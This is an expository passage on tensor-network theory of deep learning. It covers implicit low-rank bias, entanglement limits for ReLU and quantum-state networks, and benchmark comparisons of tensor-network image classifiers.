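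For incomplete data, Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021) proved a more limited result. If the loss grows only linearly for large errors, small enough initial weights keep the tensor close to a path of rank-1 tensors for any chosen training time. They also found that CP decompositions of very low rank can fit MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while random data required far higher rank. The bias towards low rank therefore suits at least these images.

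### Every node of a tree

The 2022 paper extends the analysis to trees, and so to deep convolutional arithmetic circuits. Each channel at a node has one weight vector for each of the node's k branches and one for its connections to the next level up. Their outer product is a *local component*. For a binary tree it has three vectors. Its norm follows

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=(k+1)\,\sigma^{\,2-\frac{2}{k+1}}\,g .$$

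For a binary tree, the exponent is 4/3 at every node, however many features the input has. The last column of the table above therefore applies to any two channels at the same node with equal g. For a CP decomposition over 1,024 features, the exponent is almost 2, so small components lag even further behind large ones.

Large channels at each node grow faster than small ones, so the relevant measure of simplicity has a separate value for each node. The *hierarchical tensor rank* lists, for every node except the root, the rank of the matrix obtained by separating the features below that node from all the others. These separations are called the canonical partitions. For the four-feature table, in the order {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {1,2}, {3,4}, the hierarchical rank is (2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1). After swapping features 2 and 3, it is (2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4). The CP rank is 4 in both cases.

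Razin and colleagues prove the growth equation, and also that a tree whose local components are mostly small is close to a tensor of low hierarchical rank. They do not prove that training always produces such a tree. The missing step is to show that, throughout training, g is at least as large for the leading component as for the others. They also prove that, for every tree, "lowest hierarchical rank" can be ambiguous, because two tensors may fit the same data while each has a lower rank than the other at some node.

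In their experiments, gradient descent reconstructed a tensor from 2,048 randomly chosen entries out of 4,096.

| Model | Target | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Product of three matrices | 64 × 64, rank 5 | 0.001 |
| CP decomposition | 16 × 16 × 16, CP rank 5 | 0.001 |
| Binary tree | 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, rank 5 at every node | 0.005 |

No model's width forced this result. The tree, for instance, had 512 channels at each interior node. Its singular values for the split between {1,2} and {3,4} grew one after another, as predicted, but those for the split between {1,3} and {2,4} did not. The solution had a high CP rank, so training lowered only the ranks that belong to the tree. With far fewer known entries, training found solutions with fewer terms than the target, so the same bias can make a solution too simple.

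### A second push towards locality

Each entry in the hierarchical rank equals the separation rank between one block of the input and the rest, so a low entry means that the circuit relates that block to the rest only weakly. Pooling geometry limits how strongly a narrow circuit can relate regions that are far apart in the tree. The growth equation suggests that training also keeps these relations weak in a wide circuit that could represent strong ones.

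Convolutional networks perform poorly on long-range tasks, and researchers usually attribute this to their architecture. If training is partly responsible, changing the training objective should help. Razin and colleagues tested this on ResNet18 and ResNet34, standard convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers, using two tasks whose range they could control.

In the first task, the network must decide whether two CIFAR-10 photographs on a black background show the same kind of object. The gap between the photographs ranges from 0 to 160 pixels, and at 160 they sit at opposite edges of the image. This task used 5,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In the second task, Pathfinder, the network must decide whether a dashed curve connects two circles, and the length of the curve sets the distance.

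They added a penalty to the loss that discourages separable functions. If a function is a product g(X_I)·g′(X_J), changing the pixels in region J only rescales its gradient with respect to the pixels in region I, so the gradient's direction either stays the same or reverses. During training, they replaced region J with pixels from another image and penalized the network when the gradients before and after the replacement were nearly parallel, measured by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them.

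Without the penalty, test accuracy fell steadily as distance increased, and often approached the 50 percent expected from guessing. ResNet34 still did better than chance on Pathfinder curves of 9 dashes, so the researchers added curves of 11. The penalty substantially improved accuracy for both networks on both tasks. Weight decay and dropout, which are standard regularization methods, did not prevent the decline in accuracy, but ResNet18 trained with both dropout and the penalty was accurate at every distance.

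The networks without the penalty always fitted all their training images but failed to generalize. The photograph task also requires little capacity, because its separation rank between the two photographs is at most 10, as in the clothing task for graph networks. Both facts support the claim that training, and not only expressiveness, limits convolutional networks on long-range tasks.

The evidence for the rank mechanism is weaker. Nobody measured the separation ranks of the trained networks, and the theory does not strictly cover ResNets because they use ReLU. In the photograph task, the researchers also chose the two photographs as regions I and J, which gave the training procedure a hint about where to look for a relation. In Pathfinder, they used random 2-by-2 patches, so the improvement is better evidence that the method works without such hints. The penalty also rewards only a moderate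 rise in rank. If a function has separation rank R, its gradients for a fixed region I lie in a space of at most R dimensions, and the average penalty over independent random contents of J cannot fall below 1/R. It can already fall from 1 to 0.1 as the rank rises from 1 to 10.

### Whether a norm can describe the preference

A norm measures the size of a vector or matrix as a single number. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, and many theorists hoped that some other norm would similarly describe the solutions neural networks reach. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that two-layer matrix factorization finds the solution with the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values. In 2019, Arora and colleagues conjectured that no norm describes which solution gradient descent prefers.

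Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give an example that favours Arora's side. Three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are known, and the network has to fill in x:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
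| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The *effective rank* is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to add up to 1. It is largest at x = 0, where the nuclear norm is smallest. It approaches 1 only as x goes to infinity, where every norm also goes to infinity.

Under the growth equation, a singular value whose growth rate is proportional to its size, or to a higher power of it, can never reach zero in finite time, so the determinant of W keeps the sign it had at the start. With common random initializations, the determinant is positive half the time. When it is positive, w₁₁w₂₂ must stay larger than w₁₂w₂₁. As the network fits the data, w₁₂w₂₁ approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so the missing entry, w₁₁, must grow without limit. By the time each known entry is within 0.01 of its target, the absolute value of w₁₁ is above 98.

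This example does not strictly refute the 2017 conjecture, which assumes that training converges to a finite matrix. Razin and Cohen therefore also replace the known 0 with a small number. If that number is 0.01, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 0.01 and a norm of 2, but training from a positive determinant drives x to at least 100 as the loss goes to zero. The effect weakens as the replaced entry gets larger. When the initial determinant is negative, the argument does not imply that x grows.

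The example shows that norm minimization does not describe gradient training in every case, but it may still describe some. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that low-rank recovery results hold under certain regularity conditions on the measurements, although the general nuclear-norm conjecture is false. According to a result summarized in *Continuous Representation Methods, Theories, and Applications* (2025), training tends towards low rank when shared rows and columns connect the known entries, and towards low nuclear norm when they do not. The three known entries in the 2-by-2 problem are connected, so they fall under the low-rank case. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (Hou, Sra and Yurtsever, 2025) also reports that the low-rank bias persists when the factors grow without bound, as they do in this example.

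### Training data that remove the preference

*The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in state-space models, the preference for low rank also depends on the training data. The paper studies a single layer whose matrix A, which carries the state from one step to the next, is diagonal. Rank here means the rank of A, which is the number of separate memories the layer keeps, not the separation rank.

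For training sequences of length κ, each diagonal entry a of A follows

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,c\,\big(\gamma_0+\gamma_1a+\gamma_2a^2+\dots+\gamma_{\kappa-2}\,a^{\kappa-2}\big),$$

where b and c are the matching entries of the input and output matrices. The coefficients γ depend on the training data and on the current errors. If γ₀ is close to zero, small entries barely move and large ones run ahead, as in the factorizations. If γ₀ is large, it moves even the tiniest entries. With bcγ₀ equal to 0.1, entries that start at 0.001 and 0.0005 are both near 0.1 after one unit of time, and neither has a meaningful lead.

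The size of γ₀ depends on the second-to-last element of each training sequence. Slutzky and colleagues consider sequences labelled by a model whose A has rank 1. They prove that training recovers the labelling model's behaviour, including on longer sequences, if every training sequence is non-negative and ends in two zeros, and at least one is not all zeros. They also prove that adding certain other sequences, even with correct labels, can make the trained model fail to generalize, and they demonstrate such failures in experiments, including one with an S4 network trained on CIFAR-10. The growth equation explains how the added sequences cause these failures.

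### Grokking in matrix product states

When training starts from large random weights, the initial tensor is highly entangled and learning has to remove entanglement. Pomarico, Monaco and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking as an entanglement transition in tensor network machine learning*, connect this removal to *grokking*, in which accuracy on new data jumps long after a model has begun to fit its training data. They trained matrix product states as classifiers and measured the entanglement of the trained tensor, not of the data.

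One task was to tell dresses from sneakers in Fashion-MNIST pictures shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels, with 60 pictures of each kind split evenly between training and testing. At the start, the entanglement followed a volume law, meaning that the entanglement across a cut in the chain grew in proportion to the cut's distance from the nearer end, up to the limit set by the width. Test accuracy jumped after about 60 training sweeps along the chain, and the entanglement fell sharply at about the same time. Accuracy reached 88 percent after 100 sweeps.

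The other task was to tell liver tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 20 groups of genes, with test samples from a separate study. In all 20 groups, entanglement grew almost in proportion to distance at the start of training. By the end, it grew roughly as distance to a power between 0.5 and 0.8, slower than a volume law but faster than an area law. However, test accuracy ranged from 48 to 78 percent, and only about 60 percent of the groups showed grokking. In two groups of 48 genes, entanglement at the middle of the chain rose above its starting value.

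A chain with random weights starts near the highest entanglement its width allows, so learning almost any pattern is likely to lower the entanglement, whether or not the pattern holds for new data. The experiments support this. Pomarico and colleagues conclude that grokking came with an entanglement transition, but that the transition often happened without it.

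## Whether the results carry over to ordinary networks

The rank limits hold for networks that combine their inputs by multiplying them. Most networks in use instead apply ReLU or a similar activation function. They also have *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalize the values between layers. Alexander and colleagues found experimentally that such networks lose accuracy when shuffling raises the entanglement of their data, but the theorems do not imply this. How much of the theory still applies depends on which of these features a network has.

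### ReLU and max pooling

*Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* keeps the structure of the convolutional arithmetic circuit and changes only the operation that joins two positions. Where the circuit computes a·b, an ordinary network applies ReLU to both numbers and pools them, which gives

$$g(a,b)=\max(a,b,0)\quad\text{or}\quad g(a,b)=\max(a,0)+\max(b,0)$$

for max pooling and average pooling. (The factor of ½ in the average disappears into the next layer's weights.) If g replaces multiplication in every outer product, the tree formula still produces a tensor. Its entries are now the network's outputs for every arrangement of M template patches, not the coefficients of a polynomial.

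With max pooling, the network remains universal, meaning that it can produce any such table if it is large enough. For example, it can produce a table with a single 1 by subtracting one channel from another that outputs 1 everywhere. The subtracted channel takes the maximum of N tests, one per patch, that each return 0 if the patch matches its template and 1 otherwise, so it outputs 0 for the chosen arrangement and 1 for all others.

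With average pooling, the network is not universal. Its last pooling layer adds a number computed from the left half of the input to one computed from the right half, and the output layer is linear. The score is therefore F(left) + G(right), and its separation rank is at most 2, however wide the network is. With 2-by-2 windows, the score is a sum of four functions, one per quadrant, which may be why the average-pooling networks with square windows did worse at judging the symmetry of blobs. Practical networks avoid this limit if they apply nonlinear layers after the last pooling step.

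The depth theorem survives only in part for max pooling. Some deep networks still need a shallow counterpart with at least

$$\frac{2}{MN}\min(r_0,M)^{N/2}$$

channels, which is 3 × 10^60 for 64 patches, 100 templates and 100 channels. The example that proves this is again the test of whether neighbouring patches match, with the output lowered by 1 when every pair does. The factor 2/(MN) appears because one shallow channel with max pooling can have a rank of up to MN/2, whereas one with product pooling has rank 1.

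But, as with the recurrent networks that use a maximum, this result no longer covers almost all weights, because the maximum can discard every patch but one. A shallow network with one channel can then match the deep one. Cohen and Shashua expect such cases to become rare in wide networks but do not prove it. They simulated 1,000 random networks at each of three widths, with eight patches and three templates, and the ranks moved towards the maximum of 81 as the number of channels rose from 2 to 8.

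They conclude that arithmetic circuits benefit more from depth than ReLU networks do, and conjecture that better training methods could make the circuits superior in practice. Cohen and colleagues repeat this judgement in their 2017 survey, but note that much more research has gone into training ReLU networks. The comparison only measures how much a deep network gains over a shallow one of the same type. Khrulkov and colleagues' results with recurrent networks suggest the opposite, since networks using the maximum outperformed those using the product on both of their datasets.

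### How ReLU networks escape the rank limit

The limit on separation rank, on which the entanglement theorem depends, fails completely for max pooling. Let i and j be whole numbers of at least 1, one computed from each half of the input. Then

$$\max(i+1,\,j)-2\max(i,\,j)+\max(i-1,\,j)$$

is 1 if i equals j and 0 otherwise. Three channels are therefore enough to test equality, however many values i and j can take. A network with product pooling needs one channel for every value.

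In the hardest example for the tree, each of the first 32 binary features must equal its partner among the last 32. The circuit needs 2^32 channels for this, but a max-pooling network without weight sharing needs three per layer, because each half of the tree can combine its 32 bits into one whole number and the last layer can compare the two.

This solution is impractical because the network must compute numbers as large as about four billion with an error of less than 1. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such weights. As with the earlier rank-3 matrix that labels every pair correctly with a tiny margin, a narrow network can represent the function only with extreme precision. The entanglement condition may therefore still describe what narrow ReLU networks learn, but it cannot describe what they can represent.

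### Skip connections and normalization

Skip connections do not take a network outside the theory. Nie (2025), in *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, describes a large image classifier without activation functions, whose layers compute

$$x^{l+1}=x^l+B^l\big((A_1^l x^l)\odot(A_2^l x^l)\big).$$

Here ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product, and A₁, A₂ and B are linear maps, which can be small convolutions. Each block doubles the degree of the polynomial the network computes, and L blocks unfold into a tree with 2^L leaves.

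Every leaf of this tree holds a copy of the whole image, as processed by the first layer, whereas each leaf in the trees of Alexander and colleagues holds one feature. Nie's middle-sized model has 44 blocks, so its tree has about 1.8 × 10^13 leaves. Although the network is exactly a tree tensor network, no edge separates one region of the image from the rest, so there are no canonical partitions and the entanglement theorem does not apply.

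Whether normalization breaks the correspondence depends on its type. Batch normalization uses fixed scales and shifts once training ends, so it merges into the neighbouring linear layer. Layer normalization divides by a statistic computed from the current input, so the output is no longer a polynomial. Nie tests versions with and without layer normalization and treats only those without it as tensor networks.

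### Entanglement limits without multiplication

Physicists use general neural networks to represent quantum states, so they have studied the entanglement of these networks. In a *neural quantum state*, the network takes a configuration of n particles, usually spins with two possible values, and outputs the amplitude of that configuration. The squared magnitude of the amplitude is proportional to the configuration's probability.

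Paul (2025), in *Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states*, limits the entanglement by the number k of nonlinear operations in the network. For any group of spins, it is at most of the order of

$$k\ln n .$$

The network may have skip connections. The proof has four steps.

1. A network with k nonlinear units depends on its input only through at most k + 1 weighted sums.
2. If the network's function is smooth enough, a polynomial of degree d approximates it with an error that shrinks exponentially in d.
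3. Each weighted sum splits into a part a from one group of spins and a part b from the other. Multiplying out the polynomial gives a limited number of products. For example, (a + b)³ gives the four products a³, 3a²b, 3ab² and b³.
4. A degree proportional to n makes the error so small that the Fannes–Audenaert inequality, which Theorem 1 of Alexander and colleagues also uses, carries the limit over to the original network.

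The smoothness condition is essential. The equality test on 64 features needs only three ReLUs, applied to the single weighted sum i − j, yet its entanglement between the halves is 32 ln 2 (about 22.2). The limit does not apply to it because its weights grow exponentially with the number of features, n. Paul excludes such cases by requiring the function to stay smooth and bounded on a scale that does not depend on n. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which has a corner. It does cover smooth relatives such as GeLU, and Paul's numerical tests suggest that ReLU behaves the same way.

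The dependence on n cannot be improved. A network with one nonlinear unit can test whether n spins of value +1 or −1 sum to zero, and this function's entanglement between two halves of the spins grows as ½ ln n. The entanglement of a tensor chain of fixed width cannot keep growing with n.

The limit does not constrain networks of ordinary size. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 1,024 inputs, and one convolutional layer with 16 channels and stride 1 applies its activation function 16,384 times. The limit would be on the order of 100,000, while the entanglement between two halves of 1,024 binary features cannot exceed 355. Paul's simulations of 22 spins show the same crossover, with random networks of cosine units reaching a volume law only when the number of units was at least comparable to the number of spins.

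Locality also limits entanglement. Jia et al. (2020), in *Entanglement area law for shallow and deep quantum neural network states*, study functions that are products of many factors, where each factor can be any function of a few neighbouring spins. Locally connected shallow networks and restricted Boltzmann machines are special cases. Suppose each factor covers three neighbouring spins in a chain. A cut through the chain splits only two factors, which together involve two spins on each side. Two spins have four configurations, so the rank is at most 4 and the entanglement at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39, however long the chain is.

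In two dimensions, the same argument gives an area law, because only factors at the border of a region matter. The entanglement guaranteed for the overlapping convolutional circuits of Levine and colleagues also grows only with the border once the region is wider than the stacked filters can reach. Jia et al. prove an area law for deep Boltzmann machines with local connections, and argue that the function that classifies locally smooth images obeys one too. Their claim about images concerns the labels, so the measurements of mutual information in photographs are not evidence for or against it.

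### Wave functions and classifiers

These limits say less about classifiers than about quantum states, because the entanglement of a state is a physical property, whereas the entanglement of a classifier's scores depends partly on how we write them. Take two features with values +1 and −1 and the score x₁ + x₂. Its table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

with an entanglement of 0.69. The exponential of the score is e^{x₁}·e^{x₂}, a single product with no entanglement. A classifier predicts the category with the highest score, so taking the exponential of every score changes no prediction. Taking the exponential of a wave function's amplitudes would give a different physical state.

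A wave function and a classifier also differ in which inputs matter. A wave function's entanglement depends on its amplitudes for all configurations. A classifier has to be right only on inputs that occur, but its scores on all other inputs still affect the entanglement of its table. The data tensor of Alexander and colleagues differs from both because it depends on the data and not on any network.

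Jreissaty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Entanglement and optimization within autoregressive neural quantum states* that one nonlinear function can strongly affect entanglement. They studied recurrent networks and Transformers that predict each spin from the previous ones. The Transformers had skip connections and layer normalization. They drew the weights at random and simulated chains of up to 256 spins. In recurrent networks of 20 spins with the usual softmax output, average entanglement peaked at an intermediate weight size and was low for large weights. Replacing softmax with a function that squares the outputs and divides by the sum of the squares restored the entanglement at large weights.

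The likely reason is that softmax concentrates probability on the largest outputs as the weights grow. It turns the outputs 1 and 2 into probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and 10 and 20 into 0.00005 and 0.99995. Squaring the outputs and normalizing them gives 0.2 and 0.8 in both cases. When nearly all the probability falls on a few configurations, little entanglement is possible. These results describe typical networks before training and don't establish the limits of what either architecture can represent.

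### Tensor networks as image classifiers

If the multiplicative structure suited real data well, tensor networks trained directly as classifiers should perform comparably to ordinary networks. The field began with a matrix product state that Stoudenmire and Schwab trained on MNIST in 2016. MNIST is now too easy to distinguish good models from mediocre ones, so most later work also reports results on Fashion-MNIST.

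Tensor networks have improved steadily on that dataset. *Machine learning with tree tensor networks, CP rank constraints, and tensor dropout* (Chen and Barthel, 2023) reports 90.3 percent for a tree whose nodes have low CP rank. *Deep tensor networks with matrix product operators* (Žunkovič, 2022) reports 91.7 percent for stacked layers whose weight matrices are chain-shaped tensor networks. *Tensor-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hsing and Tu, 2026) collects many earlier results and adds new ones. The table combines these figures.

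| Model | Fashion-MNIST test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matrix product state | 88.0% |
| Two-dimensional grid (PEPS) | 88.3% |
| XGBoost | 89.8% |
| Low-rank tree (Chen and Barthel) | 90.3% |
| Matrix product state with skip connections and ReLU | 91.5% |
| Stacked chain-shaped layers (Žunkovič) | 91.7% |
| Deep Tree Tensor Network (Nie) | 92.4% |
| Ordinary convolution, one layer | 92.5% |
| Tensor kernels, one layer (Hsing and Tu) | 93.1% |
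| VGG-16 | 93.5% |
| Tensor kernels, two layers (Hsing and Tu) | 93.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 93.7% |

The plain chain and grid tensor networks did worse than XGBoost, which ignores how the pixels are arranged. An ordinary network with one convolutional layer of 256 filters and one hidden layer of 128 units matched or beat every tensor network that works on the whole image.

Hsing and Tu use tensors only inside the filters. An ordinary 3-by-3 filter has nine weights. Their filter turns each pixel value x into the vector (x, 1 − x) and contracts the nine vectors with an unrestricted tensor of 2^9 = 512 weights, so it can represent any interaction among the nine pixels that is linear in each one. Their networks apply a sigmoid function between tensor layers and a ReLU before the output, so the network as a whole is not multilinear.

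A two-layer version with 32 channels per layer reached 93.6 percent. The deep convolutional networks VGG-16 and GoogLeNet have 23.5 and 4.4 times as many parameters. The comparison with them is biased toward the tensor kernels, because the figures for the two large networks come from the paper that introduced the dataset in 2017, not from new training runs. Hsing and Tu also reported each run's best test accuracy over 400 or 800 passes through the data, which uses the test images to choose when to stop. The fairest comparison is with the one-layer convolutional network, which they trained in the same way. The tensor kernels' advantage over it is 0.6 points.

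They attribute the weak results of whole-image tensor networks to a mismatch between the networks, which physicists designed for long-range quantum correlations, and images, which depend mostly on local patterns. Martyn and colleagues' block networks support this view, because they did well with no entanglement between small squares of pixels.

Tensor networks can also fail because they overfit. *Deep convolutional tensor network* (Blagoveschensky and Phan, 2020) builds a tensor network with local filters, shared weights and several layers, the features usually credited for the success of convolutional networks. A shallow version did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with few parameters. Adding layers increased overfitting and lowered test accuracy, and every version did badly on CIFAR-10. Rank limits cannot explain these failures, because a network that overfits does not lack capacity.

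### ImageNet

Nie reports competitive results on ImageNet, a much harder test with photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Network | Accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Tree Tensor Network, small | 77.2% | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.2% | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Small, with layer normalization | 79.4% | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Swin-T | 81.3% | 29.0 | 4.5 |
| Large, with layer normalization | 82.4% | 35.9 | 12.3 |

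ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network and Swin-T is a Transformer for images. The model in the first row is a true tensor network and matches ResNet-50 with half the parameters. On CIFAR-10, the small model with layer normalization reached 95.0 percent accuracy, compared with 94.4 percent for ResNet-18 and 45 percent for the earlier chain of Khrulkov and colleagues.

These results show that multiplication can replace ReLU in a large image classifier. Some comparisons are loose, since Nie's models trained for 300 passes through the data and the paper gives no figure for ResNet-50. The large model beats Swin-T by about a point but needs nearly three times as many operations. Layer normalization, which breaks the tensor-network form, adds 2.2 points to the small model after 300 passes and 5.6 points after 90, so it seems to help mainly by speeding up training.

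The results are weak evidence for the entanglement theory because the model's preference for nearby pixels comes from small convolutions, as in an ordinary network, rather than from the shape of its tree.

### Small datasets and weak baselines

Valverde and colleagues criticize the field for testing mostly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and for comparing too little with current vision and language models. Nie's ImageNet results are an exception. Chen and colleagues list scalability and reproducibility among the open challenges where AI and quantum information meet. Sources also disagree on the Fashion-MNIST accuracy of a tree network that Stoudenmire published in 2018, which Valverde and colleagues give as 89.9 percent and Hsing and Tu as 89.0 percent.

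Valverde and colleagues attribute the absence of tensor networks from leading AI systems to immature software, hardware built for other computations, and a field led by physicists and mathematicians, rather than to a theoretical limitation. These factors may explain the shortage of large experiments, but not why tensor networks perform worse than a single convolutional layer on Fashion-MNIST, where computing power is hardly an obstacle.

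They also name a technical problem closer to the theory, which is that nobody has a good way to apply an activation function to a tensor stored as a network. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so a program has to rebuild the full tensor first, and the result may not compress again. For example, the matrix with entries i − j, for i and j from 1 to 1,000, has rank 2, but after ReLU sets its negative entries to zero, its rank is 999.
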